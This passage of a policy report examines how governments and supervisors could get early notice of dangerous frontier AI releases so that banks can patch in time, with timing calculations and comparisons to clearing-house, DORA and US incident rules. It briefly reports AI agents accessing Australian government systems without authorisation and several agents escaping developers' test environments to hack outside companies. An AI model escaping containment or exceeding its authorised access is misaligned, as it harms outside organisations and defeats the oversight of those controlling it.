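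AISI was also short of capacity that month because it had not yet resumed most of the tests it stopped after the summer's incident with AI agents. The American official whom Politico quoted gave the companies' nationality, rather than that incident, as the reason to keep models away from the institute.

### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers can again give the British government early access to their models without getting into trouble with the US government. Butcher credits private lobbying by the AI minister. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had commented when Reuters asked, so the first reports of the change relied on the Telegraph alone.

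AISI's later work supports them. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, and it almost certainly needed OpenAI's help to do so. It is less clear whether that help began before the model's release on 17 November.

The reversal lets developers share their models with Britain, but they can still choose not to, and the White House can repeat its request whenever a new model worries it. Britain's access was restricted for about a month in the autumn, until a minister's persistence restored it. A country with less influence in Washington might have waited longer.

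### Who should test first

The American case is stronger than the remark about nationality suggests. Each extra copy of a model, or account with access to it, gives thieves another target. The US government may also want to know what a model can do before other governments do, especially if the model has found flaws in systems the government uses. A developer that gets two sets of test results in the same week may have to satisfy two governments that disagree.

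The argument about theft is the weakest of these. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that the AI companies themselves could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping a model from a British government laboratory reduces the risk of theft only slightly. AISI's trouble with its test environment in the summer is a better reason for caution, though the institute has since rebuilt it.

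Banks in London, New York and Frankfurt send each other payments all day. Large American banks also have big operations in London, so a warning that helps British supervisors protect the City also protects American banks. The Bank of England said in November that shared technologies and suppliers were deepening the connections across the financial system. AInauten's *Global cooperation needed to tackle AI threats, says Bank of England governor*, a summary of a Guardian report from July, reports that Bailey warned the US would not be able to achieve its ambitions alone.

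Independent testing is also a check on mistakes in the NSA's classified benchmark. AISI publishes much of its work, so American agencies can read it even if they don't have access to the model. The Federal Reserve, for example, could read AISI's results on Mythos Preview while it was still waiting for the model.

The order matters mainly because it uses up time. In the sample notice, the US government can have the invented model Heron 3 from 13 February 2027, trusted partners get it on 15 March, and all paying customers get it on 12 April. Suppose AISI needs 18 days, as long as the private laboratory SecureBio took with GPT-6.2 Astra.

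- If AISI starts on the same day as the Americans, it finishes on 3 March, and banks have 40 days before the wider release.
- If it has to wait until the American review ends on 15 March, it finishes on 2 April, and they have 10.

A bank that needs three weeks to test and install a patch would be ready in time under the first arrangement but 11 days late under the second. If a developer skips the partner stage and releases the model to everybody on the day the review ends, the British tests begin on the same day as the attackers' tests.

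The two governments have already tested one model together, Kimi K3. Its developer was Chinese and anyone could use it, so neither government had a national company to protect. Testing an unreleased American model together would need more trust, but they already have a procedure for joint testing.

Much of the disagreement would also disappear if governments separated notice of a model from access to it. The American arguments are about who gets to run the model, and none is a good reason not to tell the Bank of England that a dangerous model is due on 12 April and that banks should update their browsers and remote-access products before then. Washington could insist on testing first and still send that message on the first day. It would have to trust the Bank with a market-sensitive date, but central banks routinely keep such secrets, including their own interest-rate decisions.

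### The euro area, Canada and Australia

The European Union's AI Office has the legal rights to notice and access that Britain's AISI lacks, but it has no duty to pass on what it learns to the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks. A standing agreement between the two institutions could fix this without new legislation, as long as it respected the AI Office's duty of confidentiality.

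Canada's advantage is that it can gather the right people quickly, as the meeting of its officials and bank executives on 10 April showed. With early notice, they could have met in March.

Ingham reports that OpenAI admitted its agents had accessed some Australian government systems without authorisation. Because OpenAI is a foreign company, the Australian authorities depended on it, or its government, to explain what had happened. A rule requiring early notice of releases might not have helped, because an agent can cause harm abroad while its developer is still testing it. Australia would also need a promise of prompt incident reports.

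Japan and Singapore, like Canada, have AI safety institutes. An institute gives a developer someone to contact, but it can warn a central bank about an unreleased model only if the developer or another government tells it first.

### The G7 and the Financial Stability Board

The most promising international route is the Cyber Expert Group of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. The Bank of England and the US Treasury jointly chair this little-known committee. The US Treasury is also a lead agency for the American review of new models, so it could prepare a short unclassified notice and send it to London the same afternoon.

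It has no public obligation to do so. Bailey told Hillier that the group planned to significantly speed up and expand its AI work, and he spoke of a common understanding and consistent approaches to monitoring, testing and preparedness. A duty to warn each other would fit within that work, but he did not mention one. The American order's confidentiality rules also limit what officials may do with a developer's model. Unless the unpublished framework allows sharing with allies, a Treasury official might need the developer's permission first.

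A G7 arrangement would cover Japan and Canada but leave out Australia, India and Singapore. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Bailey chairs, includes all five, as well as the European Central Bank. Bailey asked Anthropic to brief the FSB's members. A briefing reaches many central banks on the same day and comes from the people who know the model best. But it depends on the company agreeing to take part, and it doesn't entitle members to another briefing when the next model arrives, whether from Anthropic or another developer.

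The FSB's broad membership also limits what a developer could tell it. Its members include authorities from China and Russia, and the American government will not want a list of unpatched flaws in Western software to reach either country. An FSB notice could therefore contain little more detail than an alert sent to thousands of banks, and the detailed version would have to go to a smaller group.

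The FSB was meanwhile consulting on twelve sound practices for the use of AI in finance, including one on cyber risk that draws on early lessons from frontier models. The practices cover how financial firms use AI and manage its risks. They are recommendations, and supervisors would not learn a new model's release date through them.

### Trusted partners in other countries

A bank can also learn about a model before its own supervisor does. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, new members from 15 countries received access to a restricted model under terms agreed with the American company. Their governments had no guaranteed role. Under the American order, the US government chooses the trusted partners jointly with the developer, so it can influence which foreign banks get early access.

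In the July letter, Bailey called some restriction of access an important part of managing the risks, given what the models could do in an attacker's hands. This is difficult for foreign supervisors because an access list drawn up in the United States will tend to favour companies that matter there. It could omit a payment system used by every bank in a medium-sized country, and hardly anyone in Washington would notice. Allied governments could reduce the problem by each sending a short list of the organisations whose failure would do the most damage.

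Supervisors can get some warning from this route without anyone's permission, by routinely asking which of their banks are testing an unreleased model and when those banks expect it to become widely available. A bank might reply that its contract with the developer forbids it to say. Before the next urgent release, it would be sensible for supervisors to find out whether banks' contracts contain such a restriction and to ask developers to add an exception for supervisors.

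### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to reach an agreement on AI. The Prime Minister's Office set out plans for a "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* on 30 November 2026. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

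The parts on disclosure and independent checks could provide for early notice and pre-release access, but a developer might also satisfy them by publishing a system card on launch day and having an auditor visit once a year. To be useful to a central bank, they would need to specify who must send a notice, how many days before release, and to which office in each country. Negotiators often leave out such details to get everyone to sign.

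Agreement will be difficult anyway. Butcher expects Britain and the United States to disagree over regulation, because Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves. The Straits Times says Trump's position may be shifting, and that his AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents. The G20 also includes China, so any detailed exchange about vulnerabilities would face the same difficulty as at the FSB. Governments are more likely to agree to a modest commitment, in which each names a contact for urgent AI warnings and promises to pass on the date and general nature of a dangerous release by its own developers.

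The compact does not exist yet, and calling it a compact gives it no legal force. It may also delay domestic legislation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. Until there is a compact or a bill, AISI will still depend on developers' consent and on the US government allowing them to give it.

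## How warnings reach banks and what banks can do in time

Early notice protects a bank only once the bank patches or disconnects its vulnerable systems. Since July 2026 the US Treasury has led a clearinghouse that collects software flaws and coordinates their repair, and the Bank of England has run a forum where banks and officials share what they know about frontier models. Both help banks defend themselves, but neither is meant to announce particular models before they arrive. Thirty days' warning is probably enough for a well-run large bank that hears on the first day, but it could easily be too little for a small one.

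### From a warning to an installed patch

Suppose a supervisor warns a bank that an upcoming AI model can break into a common remote-access product, the kind staff use to work from home. The bank's security team first has to find every copy. Its list of software may miss some, because suppliers sometimes build such products into equipment they sell under another name.

If a patch exists, engineers try it on a test system and check that payments, cash machines and the mobile app still work. A manager then approves the change and schedules it, usually for a night or a weekend. An engineer installs it, with a plan for undoing it if something breaks. When a supplier runs the software, the bank can only ask the supplier to do this.

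If no patch exists, the bank has to wait for the product's maker to write one. In the meantime it can switch the product off, limit who may connect, or watch the connections more closely.

A bank needs to know when a new model will be released and which flaws to repair. In the United States, the officials who review models may know the release date, while the clearinghouse collects information about the flaws.

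### The Treasury's clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of the White House's June executive order gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its job is to find and confirm software flaws, decide which to fix first, help distribute the patches, and stop organisations from scanning the same software twice.

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle and confirmed that it came from this order. That was twelve days after the deadline, but officials said Gold Eagle was already working, so they may have met the deadline.

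The Treasury houses the clearinghouse, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Engineers from government and industry sort the confirmed flaws and work on fixes. An official said they would also use closed models such as Mythos to search for flaws.

In mid-August CISA and the Treasury released software that screens and organises incoming reports, according to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). It works inside VINCE, the Carnegie Mellon University platform that CISA already uses to disclose flaws to software makers. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that Gold Eagle does not replace ordinary disclosure through VINCE, and that companies should still report attacks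 through the usual incident channels.

Removing duplicate reports saves a lot of work. If ten banks scan the same open-source component and each finds the same 50 flaws, the volunteers who maintain it receive 500 reports, of which 450 are duplicates. Gold Eagle should send them only 50. The volunteers then write the patches, and every bank that uses the component can install them, including banks that don't know about the clearinghouse.

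Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that, at launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect the reports. Officials were also still building a way to share details of the flaws without leaking them. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

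Early warning also depends on companies volunteering information that could embarrass them. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal agency, thinks companies may hesitate to report a flaw that nobody can fix yet, because they do not know how the law would protect them. He wants stronger legal protection for those who come forward, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

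The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main protection for companies that share information about cyber threats, shielding them from some lawsuits and antitrust claims. A White House official told reporters in July that without the act "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The act was due to expire on 30 September. Congress has extended it only until 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want it to run until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

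Gold Eagle's results are hard to judge. The White House said in July that it had begun to receive and rank flaws but gave no figures, and Wiley Rein's guide from early September gives none either. A monthly count of flaws received, confirmed and patched would reveal nothing useful to attackers and let outsiders see whether the project works.

K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) points out that Gold Eagle also operates separately from the government's review of new models. The Treasury has a leading role in both and could connect them without a new law. If the review found that an upcoming model was good at attacking remote-access products, the Treasury could move the flaws in those products to the top of Gold Eagle's list without revealing the model's name or release date.

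### British channels

The British authorities work with the industry on this subject through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which the Bank of England and UK Finance co-chair. On 14 May 2026, the group held a webinar on reducing the risks from frontier AI.

In a joint statement that month, the FCA, the Bank and the British Treasury judged that current models could already outperform a skilled human hacker, and work faster and more cheaply. They advised banks and other financial firms to prepare to fix flaws more quickly, more often and in larger numbers, automating where appropriate. They also advised firms to consider the danger from old systems that their makers no longer support when deciding how much to spend.

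The statement introduced no new requirements and set no deadlines. It also named no model or product, so a head of security could use it to argue for a bigger budget but not to decide what to patch right away.

The Bank's Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, which began in July, is better suited to specific warnings. It brings together regulators, the British Treasury, the National Cyber Security Centre and financial firms that have access to advanced models, according to Business Quarter. Members exchange information about new threats and using AI for defence. If one bank uses its model to find a serious flaw in a product that other members also use, they could hear about it quickly.

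The forum also produces practical articles. One on the Bank of England's website covers the design of harnesses, the software around a model that gives it tools and limits what it can do. Banks outside the forum can read such articles but miss the private conversations.

On 19 November UK regulators published non-binding "effective practices" for cyber risk from AI. They want firms to monitor their systems continuously, starting with those that outsiders can reach, instead of looking for flaws at intervals, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). They encourage hot patching, or installing patches automatically without interrupting the service. They also warn that an AI model can give different results when it checks the same system twice, so people need to verify what it finds.

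### Legal risks from a spoken warning

Shah criticised the unrecorded April meeting in the Yale Journal on Regulation, and thinks it exposes the five banks to liability under company, securities and consumer law if attackers later break into their systems.

Company law in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to maintain a system that brings serious risks to their attention. The main cases are *In re Caremark* and *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Directors must act on red flags and can be personally liable if they persistently ignore them. No court has decided whether a private warning from the Treasury Secretary and the Fed chair counts as a red flag. Shareholders suing after an attack would argue that it did, but neither side could produce a record of what the officials said. The shareholders would also find it hard to win because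 showing that the directors used poor judgement is not enough.

A warning without a written summary creates a problem under securities law because a listed bank's lawyers have little basis for checking whether its public statements about cyber risk are still accurate. They would also struggle to show later that they had considered the question.

Shah's consumer law argument relies on *FTC v. Wyndham*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unreasonable security. Whether security is unreasonable depends partly on what the company knew, and a personal warning from two senior officials adds to what a bank knows. This seems to be Shah's weakest argument, because the FTC Act excludes banks from the commission's jurisdiction. But banking regulators can enforce the same rule against banks, and Shah notes that a private plaintiff might rely on the standard.

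Shah wants the Treasury, the Fed and the other federal banking regulators to issue joint guidance with CISA. A supervisory letter would be enough, so the agencies could avoid the long process of making a formal rule. The guidance would have four elements:

1. Officials would call a meeting when a credible technical assessment found that a model was far better than earlier ones at finding or exploiting flaws, when someone had used that ability against software that supervised firms run, and when ordinary supervisory channels were not enough. They could still call meetings in other circumstances.
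2. Chief executives would have to attend in person. They would come at least from the systemically important banks, other financial companies that the government has designated as systemically important, and major energy and healthcare organisations.
3. The agencies would send those organisations a confidential written summary within a set period.
4. Each organisation would give the summary to its board's risk committee, record how it responded, and include the findings in its regular assessment of cyber risk.

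Supervisors may resist putting warnings in writing because courts can demand the records and because a written warning can become a kind of precedent that limits what supervisors do next time. Shah replies that the April meeting had already limited them. The executives left knowing that they had received a serious warning. Their lawyers then had to work out what it required, and supervisors cannot correct the lawyers' interpretation if they never see it.

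This reply is persuasive about supervisors but less so about banks. A written summary also proves that a bank received the warning, so a bank that did nothing might be safer without one, though that proof is a good reason for everyone else to want the summary written.

The proposal needs some changes before it could speed up patching. It would not invite small banks, and it sends the summary to a board committee without mentioning the security staff who have to act on it. It also doesn't specify a deadline for the summary. If a large bank needs less than two weeks to install a patch, the summary should arrive within a day or two.

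### Whether 30 days is enough

There are few good public figures on how long banks take to patch serious flaws. According to the British regulators' November practices, attackers with advanced AI may be able to exploit a flaw within hours or days, where they once needed weeks or months. This is an estimate of what is possible, not a measured average.

A calculation can still show which delays matter most. Larkfield AI, the invented developer in the sample notice above, plans to release its model Heron 3 to all paying customers on 12 April 2027. Assume the following:

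- The supervisor needs 3 days to turn the developer's notice into an alert and send it to banks.
- A large bank needs 2 days to find the affected systems and 7 days to test and install the patch.
- A small bank relies on a supplier to run its systems. It needs 10 days to find out from the supplier whether the alert affects it, and the supplier then needs 30 days to install the patch.
- The patch is available when the alert goes out.
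- Attackers cannot exploit the flaw until Heron 3 is on sale.

The time needed is the sum of the three steps:

days needed = alert + search + installation

This is 12 days for the large bank (3 + 2 + 7) and 43 days for the small bank (3 + 10 + 30).

| When the bank supervisor receives the notice | Days before public release | Large bank | Small bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February, when the US government can first get the model | 58 | 46 days to spare | 15 days to spare |
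| 1 March, as in the sample notice | 42 | 30 days to spare | 1 day late |
| 13 March | 30 | 18 days to spare | 13 days late |
| 31 March | 12 | Just in time | 31 days late |

Thirty days is therefore more than enough for the large bank but nearly two weeks too short for the small one. If the supplier could install patches in 14 days instead of 30, the small bank would need only 27 days and would finish in time. Faster patching would help the small bank more than an extra two weeks' notice about Heron 3, because it would also leave the bank better prepared for every later model.

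The case in the last row could easily happen, because no rule requires officials to warn banks on the first day of the government's review. If officials test a model for 18 days before they warn the bank supervisor, and the developer releases it to everyone when the 30 days end, the warning comes only 12 days before the release.

An earlier notice does not help when the patch is late. In the sample notice, 11 patches are due by 26 March. If they arrive that day, the large bank can install them by 2 April, ten days before the release, but the small bank's supplier would not finish installing them until 25 April, 13 days after the release.

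The assumption about attackers is also too optimistic. When a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can compare the new code with the old, work out what the flaw was, and attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. They don't need Heron 3 for this, because older models can build attacks on known flaws. If a patch comes out on 26 March and attackers need two days, they can start exploiting the flaw on 28 March. The large bank is exposed for 5 days and the small one for 28. To shorten these periods, the banks would have to install patches faster, however much notice they received.

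### Measures that do not need a patch

Four of the flaws in the sample notice have no repair date. A bank can still limit the damage from them, but this takes preparation, so early notice may help most with these flaws.

Switching off remote access is the most direct step a bank can take. This may be easier for a small bank whose staff mostly work in its branches than for an international bank with engineers in ten countries. Either would want to test it for an evening before relying on it for a week. A bank can also separate its payment systems from its office network, so that an attacker who gets into one cannot easily reach the other.

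A bank can also prepare to recover. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Bailey, in his August letter to the G20, stressed that firms should be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal". This means rebuilding a system on empty machines, without trusting anything the attacker may have touched. It is slow, and a bank that tries it for the first time during an attack will probably find that something is missing. Six weeks is enough time to rehearse it for one important system.

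### Patches and attacks since April

The number of known flaws rose sharply after April, but the number of patches a bank has to install has probably risen less. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed an average of almost six candidate flaws per open-source project, and a maintainer can fix several in one update. Similarly, Mozilla releases its many Firefox fixes together in new versions of the browser, so a bank does not have to install them one at a time.

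The Bank of England and the FCA asked firms which area had gained the most management attention because of frontier AI, and 64% named fixing vulnerabilities, according to Financial News. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reports that Nick Andersen, the acting head of CISA, called for "ruthless prioritization" in August. CISA has directed federal agencies to fix flaws according to the real risk that attackers will exploit them. Banks don't have to follow the directive, but they can sensibly use the same method.

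Even a short surge in patches can cause a long backlog. Suppose a bank can install 20 important patches a week and normally receives 15. If a new model raises the number it receives to 35 a week for four weeks, the backlog reaches 60. After the surge, the bank can install only 5 more patches a week than it receives, so it needs another 12 weeks to catch up. If early notice lets the bank bring in more engineers and install 30 a week during the surge, the backlog reaches only 20, and the bank clears it in 4 weeks at its usual rate. These numbers are invented, but a bank with little spare capacity would face the same problem.

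There is less evidence about attacks on banks. British financial firms reported more cyber incidents to the FCA in October 2026 than in all but one month of the previous five years. The October total was 52% higher than the previous 18-month peak, in May 2025. It does not separate attacks that used AI from others. Firms may also be reporting more because regulators are paying closer attention.

Muncaster mentions several cases in which AI agents escaped from developers' test environments and hacked outside companies. These cases prove that models can defeat some real defences, but no criminal was directing the agents, and the cases don't show how often criminals succeed against banks.

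### Large and small banks

A large bank has its own security staff and may belong to the Bank of England's forum or Project Glasswing, and the Treasury Secretary might call its chief executive. A small bank mostly depends on its suppliers.

This may not matter much for the most widely used software. In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Lee finds that a few very large companies account for much of the cyber vulnerability in the financial system, with Microsoft, Google, Cisco and Apple among the main contributors. All four were among the first partners in Project Glasswing, and small banks also benefit from their patches if someone installs them.

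Specialised suppliers are a bigger worry. A Federal Reserve study, *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* (Chang, Dice and colleagues, 2025), found that companies providing services to the 100 largest American banks and other financial institutions are often more vulnerable than their customers. About 55% of the providers were in the high-risk group, compared with 27% of the banks, according to a poster about the research. These figures come from a commercial risk model and predate Mythos. They also describe suppliers to large institutions, and a small bank has less power to make its supplier improve.

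Bob Costello, formerly CISA's chief information officer, told GovCIO Media & Research that Gold Eagle could "level the playing field" for small operators that cannot look for flaws themselves. He was talking about local governments, but small banks have the same difficulty. Gold Eagle would help them only if its information reached them in a form they could use. A bank with two security staff could act on a message such as "ask your payments supplier whether it has installed this update" far more easily than on a list of 300 flaws.

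New York's Department of Financial Services has advised the companies it supervises to review how quickly they detect and fix flaws. A small bank can do this mostly by reading its contracts. If the contract lets the supplier take 30 days to install an urgent patch, the bank should try to negotiate a shorter period before the next dangerous model arrives.

Authorities could help more by warning suppliers directly. In the example above, the small bank spends ten days finding out whether its supplier uses the affected software. If the supervisor also sends the alert to the supplier, the supplier can start checking the same day. A supplier that runs the same system for 200 banks can then protect all of them. The supervisor would have to trust the supplier with the alert, but vetting one company is easier than vetting 200 banks.

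### The Bank of England's tests

The Bank's 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test will include a scenario involving frontier AI, Business Quarter reports. The test will examine how individual firms and the wider sector respond to the disruption and restore their services, and how the disruption could affect financial stability.

Before that, in December 2026, the financial authorities will practise coordinating their response to several AI-related incidents at once. This is worth rehearsing because several bodies share responsibility for British banks' cyber defences. The industry held its own exercise in October, when CMORG simulated a failure at a global cloud provider. The Bank is also updating CBEST, a programme of security tests based on intelligence about real attackers, to reflect what attackers can now do.

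These exercises all focus on attacks and failures, so they may not show whether early notice would work. The Bank could cheaply add a check of this to the 2027 test by sending firms an invented notice six weeks before the simulated attack. It could then record when the warning reached each bank's security team, when the team found the affected software, and when an engineer or a supplier could have installed the patch. Supervisors would get real figures for the calculation above and a better idea of how many days' notice to request from developers.

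## Comparison with notification rules in finance, software, nuclear safety and health

Some notification rules require notice before a risky action. American clearing houses, for example, must tell their supervisor about a risky change 60 days before making it. Other rules require a report after something goes wrong, such as a bank's systems failing or a reactor leaking. Early notice of an AI model resembles the clearing house's notice, because the developer chooses the release date. But governments developed most methods for fast warnings, such as deadlines measured in hours and contacts on duty all night, for accidents.

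### Sixty days' notice from clearing houses

A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller in a trade and completes the trade if one of them fails to pay. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council designate a clearing house or payment system as systemically important if its failure could spread funding or credit problems and threaten the American financial system. The council designated eight in 2012.

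Section 806(e) of the Dodd-Frank Act, codified in *Operations of designated financial market utilities*, requires each designated utility to give its supervisor (the SEC, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission or the Federal Reserve) 60 days' notice of any change to its rules, procedures or operations that could materially affect the risks it presents. The notice must describe the change, its expected effects on the utility, its members and the market, and how the utility plans to manage any risks.

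The clearing house can make the change unless the supervisor objects within 60 days. If the supervisor asks for more information, the 60 days start again when the information arrives. Suppose a clearing house gives notice on 1 March that it will move its systems to a new cloud supplier. The supervisor asks for test results and gets them on 10 April, so the period ends on 9 June instead of 30 April. If the supervisor decides that the change is novel or complex, it can extend the period by another 60 days, to 8 August.

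The supervisor can allow a harmless change to take effect early. The derivatives regulator's version of the rule (in the eCFR) lets a clearing house request a faster review if the change would materially reduce risk. In an emergency, a clearing house can make a change first and report it within 24 hours, but the supervisor can then order the clearing house to modify or reverse it.

This scheme combines early notice with approval and penalties. The U.S. Code gives the supervisor the same enforcement powers over a designated clearing house as over an insured bank, including fines and cease-and-desist orders. The supervisor must also send the Federal Reserve a complete copy of every notice at the same time as it handles the notice, and consult the Fed before finishing the review.

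A supervisor can still put too much trust in a firm's own analysis. In 2015 the SEC let the Options Clearing Corporation, which guarantees trades in American stock options, adopt a plan to raise capital from the exchanges that own it and pay them dividends in return. Other firms sued, and in *Susquehanna International Group v. SEC* (2017) a federal appeals court found that the SEC had relied on the clearing house's analysis without examining it properly. The SEC rejected the plan in 2019. The court was reviewing an approval under securities law, but the SEC had also considered the plan under section 806(e) and had not objected. A central bank that received a developer's test results without access to the model would find them even harder to check.

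### Telling the software maker first

Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a person who finds a flaw in software tells its maker before telling the public. The practice is based mostly on custom. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days to produce a patch. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University allows 45 days. No regulator fines a maker for missing these deadlines. They work because the finder can publish the flaw if the maker misses them, which embarrasses the maker and puts its customers at risk.

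Some software makers then give early notice themselves. Microsoft's Active Protections Program sends details of flaws to security companies around the world so that they can update their products to protect customers. In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and Microsoft investigated whether a leak from the programme had helped them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025).

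Cyber Security News reports that Microsoft first saw attempts to exploit the flaws on 7 July, the day it sent its last batch of notices to members. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro, which belongs to the programme, thought the most likely explanation was that someone in the programme had used the information. The dates are suspicious but don't prove this. An attacker who relied on the last batch would have had only hours to build an attack, so a leak would more probably have come from an earlier batch. The attackers might also have found the flaws themselves. Microsoft attributed the attacks to three Chinese hacking groups.

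The attackers could also steal cryptographic keys from a server and use them to keep their access after the owner had installed the patch.

Microsoft responded by no longer sending working exploit code to companies in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government. These companies now get a general written description instead (Paganini, 2025, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*). A company in such a country could keep every promise to Microsoft and still have to give officials the details. Before sending anyone a notice about an AI model, a central bank should therefore check whether another law would force the recipient to pass it on, because a confidentiality label or agreement would not override that law.

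### Thirty-six hours for American banks

The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021) requires an American bank to tell its main federal regulator about a serious computer incident as soon as possible and within 36 hours. Banks have had to comply since May 2022, and an email or phone call is enough. An incident counts if it materially disrupts, or is reasonably likely to materially disrupt, the bank's service to many of its customers, a business line whose failure would cost the bank a material amount, or operations whose failure would threaten the financial stability of the United States.

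The 36 hours start when the bank decides that the incident is serious enough to report, not when the incident begins. A slow investigation therefore delays the report without breaking the rule.

A bank's suppliers have a separate duty to notify a contact at each affected bank as soon as possible when an incident has disrupted, or is likely to disrupt, a service for four hours or more. If a bank has not named a contact, the supplier must tell its chief executive and its chief information officer. Small banks therefore don't have to wait for a regulator to pass the news on.

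The regulators' first draft would have covered incidents that could cause harm as well as those that did. Most commenters thought this too broad, and the final rule requires actual harm to a computer system or its data. The arrival of a new AI model would therefore not trigger a report, even if tests showed that it could break into banks. The rule sets no penalty of its own, so regulators would have to enforce it through their general powers over banks. It also does not require regulators to warn other banks.

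These reports are confidential, so the public has little evidence of how much they help. But the regulators that receive them have failed to protect other information that banks gave them. In 2025 the OCC disclosed that intruders had got into its staff's emails, which contained highly sensitive information about banks' finances. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026) describes tighter procedures, under which examiners will read the most sensitive documents at the bank instead of copying them onto government systems. The regulators also promised to tell a bank about a material breach of its confidential information within 72 hours of discovering it, compared with the 36 hours that banks have to notify them.

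Reading documents on site would suit the most dangerous part of an AI notice, the list of unpatched flaws. Two or three officials could study the list at the developer's office and leave with only the names of the affected product classes, so the list would not be stored on a government server where an intruder could steal it.

### Staged reports in the European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. A firm must report any computer incident that seriously affects the systems behind its critical functions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets three deadlines:

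- The firm sends a short initial notification within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.
- It sends a fuller intermediate report within 72 hours of the initial notification.
- It sends a final report, with the cause and the cost, within a month of the last intermediate report.

A firm that needs more than 24 hours to classify an incident still has 4 hours after classifying it to report it. If a deadline falls on a weekend, some small firms may wait until noon on the next working day, but banks cannot do this for the first two reports.

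DORA's deadline is much shorter than the American rule's, but both depend on when the bank decides that a fault is serious. Suppose a bank notices a fault at 9 a.m. on Monday and decides at 3 p.m. that it is serious. The bank must report by 7 p.m. that day under DORA and by 3 a.m. on Wednesday under the American rule. If the bank doesn't decide until 9 a.m. on Thursday, the deadlines become 1 p.m. on Thursday and 9 p.m. on Friday.

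DORA's biggest advantage is that it specifies who must pass the report on. The European Union's *Reporting of major ICT-related incidents and voluntary notification of significant cyber threats* (2022) requires the national supervisor to share the details with the relevant EU authority and, for banks, the European Central Bank. These bodies then judge whether supervisors in other member states need to know, and the EU authorities tell them as soon as possible. The other supervisors must receive the details complete and without anonymisation, according to Springlex's *Details of major incidents to be shared with other competent authorities*. Member states decide the penalties for firms that don't report.

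The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents in the first year of reporting, of which 1,056 had effects in more than one country. About 8% of all incidents affected more than ten countries. Suppliers and other outside parties caused 29%. Only 10% were cybersecurity incidents, which the authorities think may show that firms' defences mostly worked.

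The count leaves out around 15% of the incidents that firms reported, because no final report had arrived by 5 February 2026. These final reports were not necessarily late, since the one-month deadline runs from the latest update. The quality of reports was uneven because firms in different countries and sectors applied the criteria differently, and some entered dates in a field meant for sums of money. One fault at a shared supplier could also produce dozens of reports from the banks that used it. A regulator starting an AI scheme should expect uneven reports in the first year, even with a good form.

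DORA also contains something close to early notice. A financial firm may voluntarily tell its supervisor about a significant cyber threat that has not yet caused an incident. The notice describes the threat, its possible effects on the firm and its clients, and what the firm has done to prevent them. If a large bank under the ECB's supervision sends one, the national authority must forward it to the ECB immediately.

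A European bank with early access to a restricted model could use this procedure today. If the model broke into the bank's remote-access product during a test, the bank could report a threat, and the ECB could learn of it weeks before the model's public release. No developer or government would have to act first. However, the bank might need the developer's permission, and no law requires it to send the notice.

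The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes a proposed single entry point for incident reports in the EU. A company would report an incident once, and the system would send the information to every authority entitled to it. An AI developer's notice could be sent to the ECB in the same way, if the law entitled the ECB to receive it.

### Nuclear accidents

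A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, detectors at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden picked up radioactive particles from the reactor. Moscow announced the accident that evening, nearly three days after the explosion. With a prompt warning, other countries could have started measuring radiation and protecting their food supplies earlier.

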